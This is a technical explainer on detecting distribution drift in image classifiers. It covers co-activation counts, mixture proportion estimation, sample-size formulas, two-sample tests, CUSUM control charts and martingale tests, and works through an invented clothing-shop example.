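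The Kruskal–Wallis test checked whether these differences were larger than chance would explain. It ranks all 10,000 counts from lowest to highest and compares the average ranks of the three groups, so a few enormous counts cannot dominate the result. Where it found a difference at the 5% level, Dunn's test compared the groups two at a time, with a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons. Each network had nine such analyses, one for each combination of three activity thresholds and three rarity thresholds. The Kruskal–Wallis test found a difference in all nine for both convolutional networks without boots, in seven for the network without shirts, and in three for the small network.

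These tests are a weak guide to usefulness. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Myllyaho and colleagues misread a value below 0.05 as more than 95% certainty that the groups differ. With thousands of pictures, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The difference between shirts and correctly classified garments had a p-value of 0.038, although the average count for shirts was only 12% higher. At the strictest threshold for activity, shirts differed significantly from the other groups only if the threshold for rarity was also the strictest.

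They conclude that changing the withheld class makes little difference to the main results, although the margin is smaller for shirts. This holds for the direction of the effect, since unfamiliar pictures had a higher average than correctly classified ones in every setting, but not for its size. Boots averaged 76,657 more rare co-activations than the familiar pictures in the same test, while shirts averaged 4,869 more.

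In the small network, the count at these settings is always zero or one, so it works as a flag. A rare co-activation occurred for 158 of the 9,000 familiar pictures (1.76%) and 42 of the 1,000 boots (4.2%), so the flag misses almost 96% of the boots.

### From an average to a share

The arithmetic that connects a flag rate to a share is short. Take a window, meaning the batch of recent inputs over which the operator averages the signal, and suppose that it holds N inputs, of which a share p are unfamiliar. The detector flags a fraction t of the pN unfamiliar inputs (the true positive rate) and a fraction f of the (1 − p)N familiar ones (the false positive rate). Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by N gives the flag rate:

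r = p·t + (1 − p)·f

With the invented rates from the clothing shop, t = 60% and f = 5%, a window without boots has a flag rate of 5%, and every percentage point of boots adds 0.55 points. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

so a flag rate of 7.75% would mean that (7.75 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 5% of the pictures show boots.

If familiar inputs have an average signal of m_f, unfamiliar inputs have an average of m_u, and a share p of the inputs in a window is unfamiliar, then the window's expected average is m = p·m_u + (1 − p)·m_f, so p = (m − m_f) / (m_u − m_f). The same formula works for the average of any function of the signal, such as a flag that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. It doesn't work for medians, so an operator who switches to the median to get rid of outliers can no longer use it.

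A single outlier can distort the plain average. In a window of 100 pictures, one familiar garment with the highest count in the test raises the average by about 7,000, nearly as much as the 7,700 or so that ten boots would add. Averaging the logarithm of the count, or using a flag rate, limits the effect of any one picture and keeps the formula valid. The logarithm may also separate boots from familiar garments better, since their medians differ by a factor of nine and their averages by a factor of three, but nobody has tested it on these counts.

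To use the formula, an operator has to know f (or m_f) for the familiar inputs arriving now. The operator can estimate it from held-out familiar inputs, but the estimate stays right only as long as the familiar inputs stay the same. The operator also has to know t (or m_u), which requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs. A team can estimate it by withholding one of its own classes, as in the boots experiment, but the class that eventually arrives may be different.

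Small errors in these numbers matter more when t and f are close together. If the false positive rate has changed from f to f′ without the operator's knowledge, the formula returns

p + (1 − p)·(f′ − f) / (t − f)

instead of p. The small clothing network shows how bad this can get. Its rates are t = 4.2% and f = 1.76%, so a 10% share of boots raises the flag rate from 1.76% to 2.00%. The flag rate would reach the same 2.00% without any boots if 180 of 9,000 familiar pictures had a rare co-activation instead of 158. Twenty-two slightly odd T-shirts would look like 1,000 boots.

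### Ten percent boots and ten percent shirts

The large networks have a wider gap for boots, and the average works reasonably well for them. In the main network, a 10% share of boots raises the average by about 20%, from 39,146 to 46,812. In the network trained without shirts, a 10% share of shirts raises it by about 1.3%, from 37,961 to 38,448.

Suppose the shop has measured m_u with boots, but its suppliers start sending shirts. The 10% share of shirts adds 487 to the average. In the boots network, that increase corresponds to a 0.6% share of boots, so the shop would conclude that about 64 of its 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar when 1,000 are. If it had measured m_u with shirts and then received 10% boots, the formula would give a share of more than 150%. The shop could tell from a share above 100% that the calibration is wrong, but it would have no reason to doubt 0.6%.

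The example compares two networks because a class is unfamiliar only to a network trained without it. Their averages on familiar inputs differ by only about 3%, which cannot explain a sixteenfold difference in the effect. A likelier explanation is that a shirt looks much like a T-shirt, a pullover or a coat and activates the units that those garments usually activate together. The damage to the shop is the same in both cases, because neither network learned the right label and so all 1,000 labels are wrong.

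A stricter definition of rarity narrows the difference but does not remove it.

| A pair is rare below | Rise from 10% boots | Rise from 10% shirts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 44.9% | 5.0% |

The increases are larger at 0.1%, but the average also varies more by chance from one window to the next. The median count is zero for familiar garments, boots and shirts alike, so fewer than half of the pictures in each group contribute to the average.

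(Anyone who reproduces these results should be careful with one published table. For the main boots network with the middle threshold for activity and rarity below 1%, it lists a median of 15,452.5 for boots. The neighbouring thresholds give 985.5 and 1,695.5, and the average in the same table is only 9,744. The averages fit the trend, so the medians and maxima in that block probably belong to another setting.)

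Other signals show the same dependence on the kind of input. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, monitored a classifier's confidence in its chosen label instead of its inner units. They withheld each class in turn from training, then mixed it back in at increasing shares and recorded the lowest share at which at least half of 50 or more simulated runs raised an alarm. For a simple digit classifier (logistic regression), this share was 2% for ones and 7% for sevens. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, it ranged from 6% to 14%, except that the network trained without cars never raised an alarm for them.

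Networks also responded differently to the same kind of unfamiliar input. Ackerman and colleagues fed pictures of random pixels to ten digit-recognition networks, each trained without a different digit. Six of them raised an alarm once these pictures made up 1% of the inputs, while the network trained without zeros needed 21%. A value of t measured on one network therefore can't be relied on for another, even when both have the same architecture and the unfamiliar inputs come from the same source.

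When the signal is confidence, unfamiliar inputs can move the average up or down, because a classifier often gives inputs from an unknown class one of its familiar labels with high confidence. If one new class raises the average and another lowers it, the average can stay the same even as inputs from both arrive.

The average tracks the share as long as the unfamiliar inputs remain of one kind and the familiar ones do not change. If the average is 2% above its normal level in November and 4% above in December, the share has doubled, whether the unfamiliar inputs are boots or shirts. The operator needs to know only m_f for this comparison, because the unknown gap cancels out.

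To get an absolute share, the operator has to find out what is arriving, most obviously by looking at some of the flagged pictures. If nearly all of them show boots, the shop can measure t on pictures of boots that no detector has selected, such as those in a supplier's catalogue. Measuring t on the flagged boots would give 100%, because they were found by their flags. With the invented rates above, t is actually 60%, and using 100% would give an estimate of 5.8% for a window with 10% boots.

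### Other reasons for a rise

Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that if the number of rare co-activations per input increases, so does the share of inputs for which the network was not trained. Their experiment supports the reverse inference, because it shows that unfamiliar pictures have higher counts on average when every familiar class makes up the same share of the test set and every picture has the same quality. A higher average implies a larger share of unfamiliar inputs only if nothing else raised it. The evidence supports only their more cautious statement elsewhere in the paper that growing counts could indicate drift.

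The most ordinary alternative explanation is a change in the mix of familiar classes. The paper does not give counts for each familiar class, but the average for familiar pictures is so far above the median that some classes may well have much higher averages than others. If bags averaged 120,000, to take a made-up figure, the other eight familiar classes would have to average about 29,000 to give the published overall average. If a sale then raised bags' share of the pictures from 11% to 19.5%, the average count would reach about 46,800, the same as with 10% boots, even though every picture in that window was familiar.

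Picture quality can have the same effect. A picture that activates k units has k(k − 1) ordered pairs of active units, so a 10% increase in active units produces about 21% more pairs. If the same fraction of pairs is rare, the count also rises by about 21%, slightly more than a 10% share of boots would add. A noisier camera could cause such a rise, and a darker picture might activate fewer units and lower the count. Small changes in daylight triggered the activation monitors on Cheng's model race track, but nobody appears to have tested how altered pictures affect the co-activation count. Dividing each count by the number of active pairs might reduce this sensitivity, but it could also remove part of the difference between boots and other garments.

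Two changes can also cancel each other out in the average. In the network without shirts, incorrectly classified garments averaged 33,424 rare co-activations and correctly classified ones 38,167. Suppose that 10% shirts arrive in the same month that the familiar garments become harder to classify, and the network's error rate on those garments rises from 4.3% to 15.8%. If the group averages stay as published, the shirts raise the overall average by as much as the additional mistakes lower it. The monitored average stays the same while the shop's labels get much worse. The difference between correct and incorrect garments was not statistically significant in this network, so the direction of that effect is uncertain. The example shows only that a steady average is compatible with two changes at once.

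An operator can check for a changed mix by averaging the signal separately for each label that the network assigns. If there are more bags than usual but the count per bag is normal, that suggests a sale. A normal number of "sneakers" with an unusually high count per sneaker would suggest that the network is giving that label to other items. Ackerman and colleagues compared such per-label monitors with a single monitor for all labels, and the single monitor was usually as good or better, probably because each label has less data. But their simulations kept the familiar classes in their original proportions, so they did not test the single monitor on a changed mix, where it is most likely to go wrong. A shop with seasonal stock therefore has good reason to keep both.

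The co-activation experiment by Myllyaho and colleagues compared three groups of pictures from one test set and did not follow an average over a stream of inputs either. The effects of a 10% share given above are calculated from their group averages. They borrowed their design from a 2020 study by Ackerman and colleagues, which did simulate streams, in which an unseen digit arrived suddenly, arrived gradually, or came and disappeared again, but it tracked the classifier's confidence. *DeepStreamCE* (2020) is closer because it applies a stream method to activations from several hidden layers. It compresses them with an autoencoder, a network that learns short descriptions of its inputs, and then looks for outliers among clusters that it updates as inputs arrive. Neither study used the co-activation count, so neither confirms that the count's average is stable enough to follow.

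All four networks learned from the same collection of small grey pictures, and each was trained only once, with the same random seed. The two convolutional networks trained without boots give some idea of how much this may matter. They differ by a single output unit, yet the average for familiar pictures is 39,146 in one and 26,434 in the other, a third lower. Adding 10% boots raises the average by almost the same proportion in both, 19.6% and 19.3%. Relative changes may therefore carry over between training runs better than raw counts do, but two networks are weak evidence for that. Nobody appears to have published a replication with other seeds, other data or a network in industrial use, although the paper calls for an industrial test.

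### Estimates without examples of the new class

An operator who knows f but has no idea what is arriving can still give a lower limit for the unfamiliar share. No detector flags more than all of the unfamiliar inputs, so t is at most 1, and the formula becomes

p ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f)

With a flag rate of 10.5% and a false positive rate of 5%, at least 5.8% of the inputs are unfamiliar. In the shop's invented example, the true share is 10%. There is no similar upper limit, because the detector may miss any number of unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. The lower limit is also useless for the average count, because the calculation would need the maximum possible count in place of 1. The clothing network has about 116 million ordered pairs, so a 20% increase in the average would prove only that at least 0.007% of the pictures are unfamiliar.

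This is an instance of mixture proportion estimation, in which statisticians use a sample from one component (here the familiar inputs) and a sample from a mixture (the current inputs) to estimate that component's share of the mixture. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) explains why the data alone cannot determine this share. Suppose a window holds 9,000 familiar garments and 1,000 boots. The same pictures could also be 8,000 familiar garments and 2,000 pictures from an unknown source, half of them boots and half that look exactly like familiar garments. The pictures alone cannot distinguish these cases, so only the largest possible familiar share can be determined.

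For any region of possible inputs, the familiar share can be at most the share of current inputs in that region divided by the share of familiar inputs in it. The smallest of these limits over all regions is that largest possible share. For example, if 20% of familiar garments have a very low count but only 18% of the current pictures do, familiar garments make up at most 90% of the current pictures. The limit on p above comes from the same calculation, with the unflagged inputs as the region. The familiar share is at most (1 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.05) = 94.2%, so at least 5.8% of the current inputs are unfamiliar.

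The limit becomes exact if some region contains familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues call this condition irreducibility and note that almost all earlier methods depend on it. The boots come close to meeting it. None of the 1,000 boots had fewer than 524 rare co-activations, but some familiar garments did. The share of pictures below 524 should therefore shrink almost exactly in proportion to the familiar share. If boots make up 10% of a window, it should contain about 10% fewer of these pictures than a window of the same size without boots. A monitor could therefore count inputs with unusually low scores as well as those with high ones. This would require knowing only that boots never score low, not how high they score. The paper does not report how many familiar garments fall below 524, so the monitor's precision is unknown.

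If the operator tries many regions on a finite sample, some region will have a low ratio by chance, and the operator would then report unfamiliar inputs that do not exist. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, propose a method called Best Bin Estimation and prove guarantees that hold whenever a trained model can cleanly separate at least a small subset of the known class from everything else. For the shop, it would be enough for the model to recognise some garments, such as trousers, that nobody could mistake for an unfamiliar item.

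The score can also come from a classifier separate from the deployed network. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) trains one to tell the known sample from the unlabelled one, then estimates the share from the distribution of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the inputs. Such a classifier learns from the boots that are arriving, so it may separate them from other garments better than a signal designed in advance. Because it needs enough boots to learn from, it suits a weekly analysis better than a live alarm.

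Irreducibility fails when the unknown inputs cover everything that the familiar ones do. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a radiation detector, where background radiation includes every energy that the source of interest emits. The estimated share of the known component is then too high, so a drift monitor would underestimate the unfamiliar share. Shirts may be such a case if the monitor uses only the co-activation count, because their counts range from 82 to over 700,000 and almost completely overlap with those of familiar garments. The pictures themselves may still have a region that only familiar garments occupy, since no shirt looks like a sandal, so reducing each picture to one number can destroy information that would have made the share identifiable.

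A few labels can correct the error. Zhu and colleagues prove that the share becomes identifiable again if the highest probability that an input is familiar is known for some region. A simpler version uses the average over a region. For any region,

familiar share = (fraction of current inputs in the region that are familiar) × (share of current inputs in the region) ÷ (share of familiar inputs in the region)

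In the shop's table, 8,550 of the 8,950 unflagged pictures, or 95.5%, are familiar. The unflagged pictures make up 89.5% of the window and include 95% of the familiar pictures, so 0.955 × 0.895 / 0.95 gives the correct familiar share of 90%. Someone who checks a random sample of unflagged pictures can therefore replace the lower limit with an estimate without measuring t.

All of these methods assume that the familiar inputs look as they did when the operator collected the reference sample. A sale on bags breaks that assumption. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) allows the shares of the familiar classes to change, provided that each class looks the same as before, and aims to estimate the share of every class, including the new one. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives the example of face recognition at a secure entrance, where the mix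 of employees changes from day to day and visitors or intruders also appear. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) trains one classifier for each familiar class to tell that class from the unlabelled inputs, estimates each share from the scores, and treats what remains as outliers. Because the unfamiliar share is a remainder, it absorbs the errors in all the other estimates, which is a drawback when the unfamiliar share is small.

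If the familiar classes also change in appearance, the problem can become unsolvable. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that every algorithm has cases where its expected error is at least 50%, even though some classifier would make no errors. The proof covers algorithms that have labelled training data and unlabelled current data, which is what a drift monitor has. More data does not help, because the same unlabelled inputs can fit two different explanations.

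Chaudhari and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that unfamiliar inputs are separable from familiar ones, and that the familiar inputs arriving now are of kinds that also occurred in training, though perhaps much less often. The mix can then change from mostly handbags to mostly backpacks if the training set contained some backpacks. Under these assumptions, the ideal detector for a monitor flags none of the familiar kinds, however common each becomes. Its false positive rate stays at zero when the mix changes, so the flag rate is a lower limit for the unfamiliar share. A new camera that makes every coat look unlike any coat in the training set violates the second assumption, and its pictures would count as unfamiliar.

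The reference sample may itself contain unfamiliar inputs, for example if the shop collected it after the first boots had arrived. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies two unlabelled samples that mix the same two components in different proportions. If the unfamiliar shares are p and p′, the averages of any signal differ by (p − p′)(m_u − m_f). A difference of 487 could come from 0.6 percentage points more boots or from 10 points more shirts, even with a clean reference sample. A contaminated reference sample adds a second ambiguity, because the operator learns only the change in the share and not its level. If boots made up 5% of the reference sample and still make up 5% today, the average does not change.

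## Deciding when the signal has changed

A flag rate varies a little from day to day even without drift, because some days bring more odd-looking garments by chance. An operator therefore needs a rule for how large a rise counts as drift, and enough inputs to distinguish a real change from chance.

### How many inputs a change takes

The small clothing network shows how many that can be, since a 10% share of boots raises its flag rate only from 1.76% to 2.00%. Suppose the shop counts the flags in a window of N pictures and sets its alarm to go off in only 5% of windows without drift (a one-sided test at the 5% level). It also wants the alarm to go off in 90% of windows with 10% boots. That second probability is the test's power. The shop then needs

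N = [(z_α·√(r₀(1 − r₀)) + z_β·√(r₁(1 − r₁))) / (r₁ − r₀)]²

pictures, where r₀ is the flag rate without drift and r₁ the rate with it. The constants z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 1.282 cut off the top 5% and the top 10% of a standard bell curve.

The formula follows from the standard deviation of a flag rate over N independent inputs, which is √(r(1 − r)/N). The alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above r₀ to keep false alarms at 5%, and 1.282 standard deviations below r₁ to catch 90% of the real changes. The gap between r₀ and r₁ must therefore be at least the sum of these two distances. This calculation approximates the binomial distribution of flag counts with a bell curve, as does the derivation in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook.

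For the small network, the bracket is (1.645 × 0.1313 + 1.282 × 0.1400) / 0.00244, or about 162, and squaring it gives about 26,000 pictures. The table compares this number with the one for the hypothetical detector from the shop's example, which flags 5% of familiar pictures and 60% of boots.

| Share of boots | Pictures needed, small network | Pictures needed, invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26,000 | 190 |
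| 5% | 102,000 | 650 |
| 1% | 2.5 million | 14,000 |

Halving the share roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed, and so does halving the difference between the true and false positive rates. A signal that barely distinguishes one boot from one coat can therefore still reveal a large change in the mix, if the operator has enough pictures and the baseline doesn't change.

The calculation also treats r₀ as known. The baseline of 1.76% comes from 9,000 familiar pictures, so it has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, more than half of the 0.24-point rise the shop wants to detect. If the test allows for this uncertainty, its power stays below about 55% however many new pictures the shop collects. If the baseline and the window were the same size, the shop would need about 53,000 pictures in each.

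### Comparing a window with a reference set

A flag rate measures only how many scores lie above one threshold. A two-sample test compares the whole distribution of a window with that of a reference set to check whether both could plausibly come from the same source. The reference set contains the inputs that define normal behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues compared several such tests.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per input. For every possible value, it computes the share of reference inputs at or below that value and the same share for the recent window, then takes the largest gap between the two. If 30% of the reference inputs but only 18% of the recent ones score below 2, the gap is at least 12 percentage points. An embedding or a softmax output has many dimensions, so the operator runs one test per dimension. Running K tests at the 5% level would make false alarms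 more likely. The Bonferroni correction counters this by requiring at least one p-value below 5%/K before the operator declares drift.

This correction raises the required gap less than one might expect. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the required gap is 6.1 points for a single test, 7.7 for ten softmax values, and 9.2 for 128 activations. But if 10% of the recent inputs are unfamiliar and the other 90% are distributed as before, the true gap can't exceed 10 points in any dimension. At this sample size, the test on a 128-unit embedding would reliably detect a 10% share of boots only if some single unit separated boots from other garments almost perfectly.

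Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all dimensions at once. It starts from a similarity between two inputs a and b, such as κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is

MMD² = (average κ within the reference set) + (average κ within the window) − 2 × (average κ between the two)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, because inputs then resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. The operator can find out how large a value chance can produce by pooling the inputs, splitting them at random many times and recomputing MMD for each split. Unlike separate tests on each unit, MMD can detect a change in how two units vary together. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of inputs, from about 2 million for two sets of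 1,000 to about 200 million for two sets of 10,000.

A third approach trains a domain classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones. The operator trains it on half of each set and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so an accuracy clearly above 50% indicates drift. Here, too, the effect is small when few inputs are unfamiliar. If 10% of the recent inputs are unfamiliar, even a perfect domain classifier is right only 55% of the time, because it recognises those inputs but has to guess on the rest. Detecting an accuracy of 55% with 90% power takes about 850 held-out inputs, in addition to those used for training.

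### Detection rates on images

Rabanser and colleagues simulated ten kinds of change to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). These included adding noise, rotating or shifting images, altering images to fool a classifier, and removing images from one class. Where the design allowed, each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They tested between 10 and 10,000 recent images at the 5% significance level and repeated this for five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of runs in which Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the softmax values of a trained classifier detected the change.

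| Recent images | 10% affected | 50% affected | 100% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 50 | 24% | 52% | 61% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 500 | 44% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

A test that ignored the images would raise an alarm in 5% of runs, so even the results in the top row are better than chance. But when only 10% of the images were affected, the tests needed 1,000 images to detect the shift in just over half of the runs. The authors suggest that outlier detection may suit this case better.

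The averages in the table combine very different changes, so an operator can't use them as the probability of detecting a particular one. With 10,000 images, the tests detected strong noise in every run, the removal of images from one class in 70% of runs, and the weakest noise in only 10%.

With 1,000 images, tests on the softmax values detected 70% of the changes. The best version of MMD, which used features from an untrained network, detected 61%, tests on raw pixels 54%, the domain classifier 51%, and a test on only the predicted labels 46%. With 100 images, the domain classifier fell to 21%, while tests on the softmax values detected 47%. None of the methods used the trained classifier's hidden activations, so the comparison does not show whether tests on them would have done better or worse than tests on its outputs.

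Later studies support monitoring the model's outputs and using a domain classifier, although their tests gather evidence one input at a time. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, monitored how evenly a CIFAR-10 classifier spread its softmax values over the classes. When every incoming image was heavily corrupted, they detected the change within 20 to 28 images in 80% of trials. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, trained a domain classifier on camera images from a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. It detected added camera noise after an average of 14.9 iterations, compared with 38.1 for a method based on the distance to the nearest earlier example. For a new airport, the averages were 21.7 and 62.8. These results provide little evidence about the harder problem of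 detecting a shift that affects only 10% of inputs.

Tests on large samples have the opposite problem: they can detect shifts too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on the original MNIST training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as random samples from one source, and detected a shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The team judged the shift harmless. A very small p-value shows that two sets differ but not by how much, so an alarm should also report the size of the change.

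None of these tests can show whether a single image is unfamiliar, but the domain classifier helps somewhat because the operator can look at the images it most confidently assigns to the recent set. In the MNIST comparison, many of these were sixes, which is how Rabanser and colleagues found the cause.

### Control charts

A team that runs a test at the 5% significance level every day will get about 18 false alarms a year even if there is no drift. It could divide the 5% by 365, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%. But for the small network, the test would then need about 72,000 pictures a day instead of 26,000 to detect the same drift.

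Factories have faced the same problem for a century and handle it with control charts, which plot a measurement over time against a limit that triggers an alarm. The operator first collects data from normal operation to set the limit, then compares new measurements with it. Charts are described by their average run length, the expected number of measurements before an alarm. The average run length should be long while the process is stable and short once it has changed.

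The simplest chart raises an alarm whenever a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. If the values are normally distributed, each measurement has a 0.27% chance of causing a false alarm, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 measurements. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from the software vendor SigmaXL, gives this example. Run lengths vary widely, and half of all false alarms come within the first 257 measurements.

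A three-sigma chart forgets everything before the current measurement, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. For a rise in the signal, it computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

from a starting value of S₀ = 0, where x_t is the new measurement and μ₀ its normal mean. The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards as long as nothing has changed, and the maximum keeps it from falling below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h, which the documentation of the statistics program JMP calls the decision interval.

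Suppose the shop uses the invented detector to count flags per 1,000 pictures each day. Without boots, the count has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6.9. The shop sets k to 3.5 flags, about half a standard deviation, and h to 35 flags, about five standard deviations. From day 5, boots make up about 1.25% of the pictures and add an average of seven flags a day. The daily counts below are invented.

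| Day | Flags | Flags − 50 − 3.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 44 | −9.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 59 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 63 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 51 | −2.5 | 13.0 |
| 9 | 60 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 4.5 | 24.0 |
| 11 | 65 | 11.5 | 35.5 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off on day 11, although no daily count came near the three-sigma limit of 71 flags. For independent, normally distributed measurements, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations takes about 10 measurements on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation, while a three-sigma chart takes 44. Without drift, the CUSUM runs for about 930 measurements on average before a false alarm.

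The documentation for SAS, another statistics program, describes the usual way to choose k and h. The operator decides which average run lengths are acceptable with and without the change of interest, then looks up values of k and h that give them. A common choice for k is half the size of that change. A larger k suits sudden, large changes, and a smaller k suits slight changes that last.

Because the chart adds up small deviations, it also adds up errors in the baseline. If the shop estimates the normal mean from 9,000 pictures, the standard error is 2.3 flags per 1,000. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the average run length without drift falls from about 930 days to fewer than 90. If the CUSUM alarms every few months without an obvious cause, the shop should suspect an error in the baseline before a change in the pictures.

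### A control chart on embeddings

Malinovskaya and colleagues built a control chart for the embedding itself. The chart uses data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud of other points. One version, halfspace depth, is the smallest share of the cloud that a flat surface through the point can cut off. A point in the middle has a depth near one half, and a point outside the cloud has a depth of zero. Calculating depth requires no assumption about the shape of the cloud's distribution.

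For each new input, the chart computes r, the share of the predicted class's reference embeddings whose depth is no greater than the new input's. The chart signals if r is at most 5%, which means the input is among the most outlying for its predicted class. By construction, about 5% of the reference inputs also meet this condition, so the chart should raise about one false alarm per 20 familiar inputs.

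The embedding monitor flagged 31% of familiar CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 5%. Part of the excess came from the classifier's mistakes, because the chart compared misclassified images with the wrong class and flagged 84% of them. But it also flagged 26% of correctly classified images, about five times the intended rate. The choice of reference set probably explains much of the rest. Each class's reference set contained only the 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 of its 5,000 training images with the highest softmax scores, so ordinary but less clear-cut images looked unusual by comparison. The false alarm rate fell as the set grew, but larger sets were also less selective, and the main experiment can't separate the effects of size and selectivity.

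Such a chart would raise too many false alarms to be practical for checking single images, but its signal rate over many images is more useful. The chart signalled on 79% of the images from new classes, so if such images made up 10% of the input, the signal rate would rise from 31% to 35.8%. About 820 images would be enough to detect this rise with 90% power. The operator only needs to measure the 31% baseline on held-out images rather than use the nominal 5%.

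### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Martingale tests meet a stricter standard because they limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The operator can check the test after every input and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee.

The idea comes from gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new input, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. As long as nothing has changed, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

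Hindy and colleagues bet that their domain classifier would be right. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the wealth is

M = e^S / (½ + ½e)^n

so each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. If the classifier is only guessing, these factors average to 1, and the bet is fair. It takes at least 13 correct guesses to reach 100. The average of 14.9 iterations for camera noise is close to this minimum, so the classifier must have been right nearly every time.

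But with these stakes, the wealth grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62% of the time. If 10% of the inputs are unfamiliar, the best possible accuracy is 55%, and the gambler will usually go broke without raising an alarm. Smaller stakes would solve this. With the best stake for an accuracy of 55%, the wealth would take about 920 inputs to reach 100. A martingale test is valid with any stake chosen in advance or from past inputs, but the stake determines which changes the test can detect.

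Other martingale tests bet on the rank of each new score within a comparison set of earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely at first. In the classic version, the conformal test martingale, each new input then joins the comparison set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes the weakness of this design. After a change, the new kind of input gradually fills the comparison set and begins to look normal.

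A fixed reference set avoids this, but its own sampling error can look like drift. One method therefore taxes every bet in proportion to the uncertainty in the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference inputs and a 95% confidence band, the gambler makes money on average only if the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. Unfamiliar inputs have an average rank equal to the signal's AUROC, so if they make up a share p of all inputs, they move the overall average by p × (AUROC − 0.5). For a 10% share and an AUROC of 0.8, the shift is only 0.03. The gambler would then lose money on average, however long the monitor ran, unless the reference set had more than 2,000 inputs.

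Kuang and Xia replace the tax with an exact calculation. Suppose there are n reference inputs, which leave n + 1 possible ranks. If nothing has changed, the probability that input number t has rank j is

(1 + number of earlier inputs with rank j) / (n + t)

The probabilities depend on earlier ranks because all inputs share the same reference set. If that set has a wide gap between two scores, many new inputs will score inside the gap, and the formula assigns it a higher probability as they do. The gambler can then bet at fair odds without any deduction.

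The benefit was largest with small reference sets. Kuang and Xia used 20, 30 or 50 clean CIFAR-10 images as a reference and then sent 5,000 corrupted ones. Their test reached 80% detection after 28, 23 and 20 corrupted images, respectively. The taxed test never reached 80% with 20 reference images. It took 3,757 corrupted images to do so with 30 reference images and 94 with 50.

A small reference set limits even the exact method. Kuang and Xia prove a ceiling on the power of every test that keeps its false alarm guarantee for all distributions. If a normally distributed signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation and the reference set holds 100 inputs, no such test at the 5% level has more than a 26% chance of detecting the shift, even if it runs forever. With 1,000 reference inputs, the ceiling is 94%. The ceiling remains because a longer stream gives more information about the current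 inputs but none about the earlier ones, which are known only from the reference set. The same limit applied to the small clothing network, which had a baseline from 9,000 pictures and a ceiling of 55%.

A bet on high or low ranks also misses changes that cancel out. If half of the new inputs score unusually high and half unusually low, the average rank stays at 0.5. When Kuang and Xia increased the spread of a normal distribution by half without moving its mean, tests based on the average rank almost never detected the change within 1,000 inputs, while a test that bet on the distance from the middle rank detected it almost every time. The gambler can put half of the money on each bet and still end up with at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned. Splitting the money this way suits signals such as classifier confidence, which some new classes raise and others lower.

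Late changes cause a different problem, because a gambler who bets through a long quiet period loses money to the tax and has to win it back. Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial money among many gamblers, who each hold their share in cash until a different starting time. They monitored an image classifier's outputs with 1,000 reference images and sent it 8,000 clean images before corrupting the rest. Their test detected the corruption after a median of 51 images, while the older taxed test needed 245.

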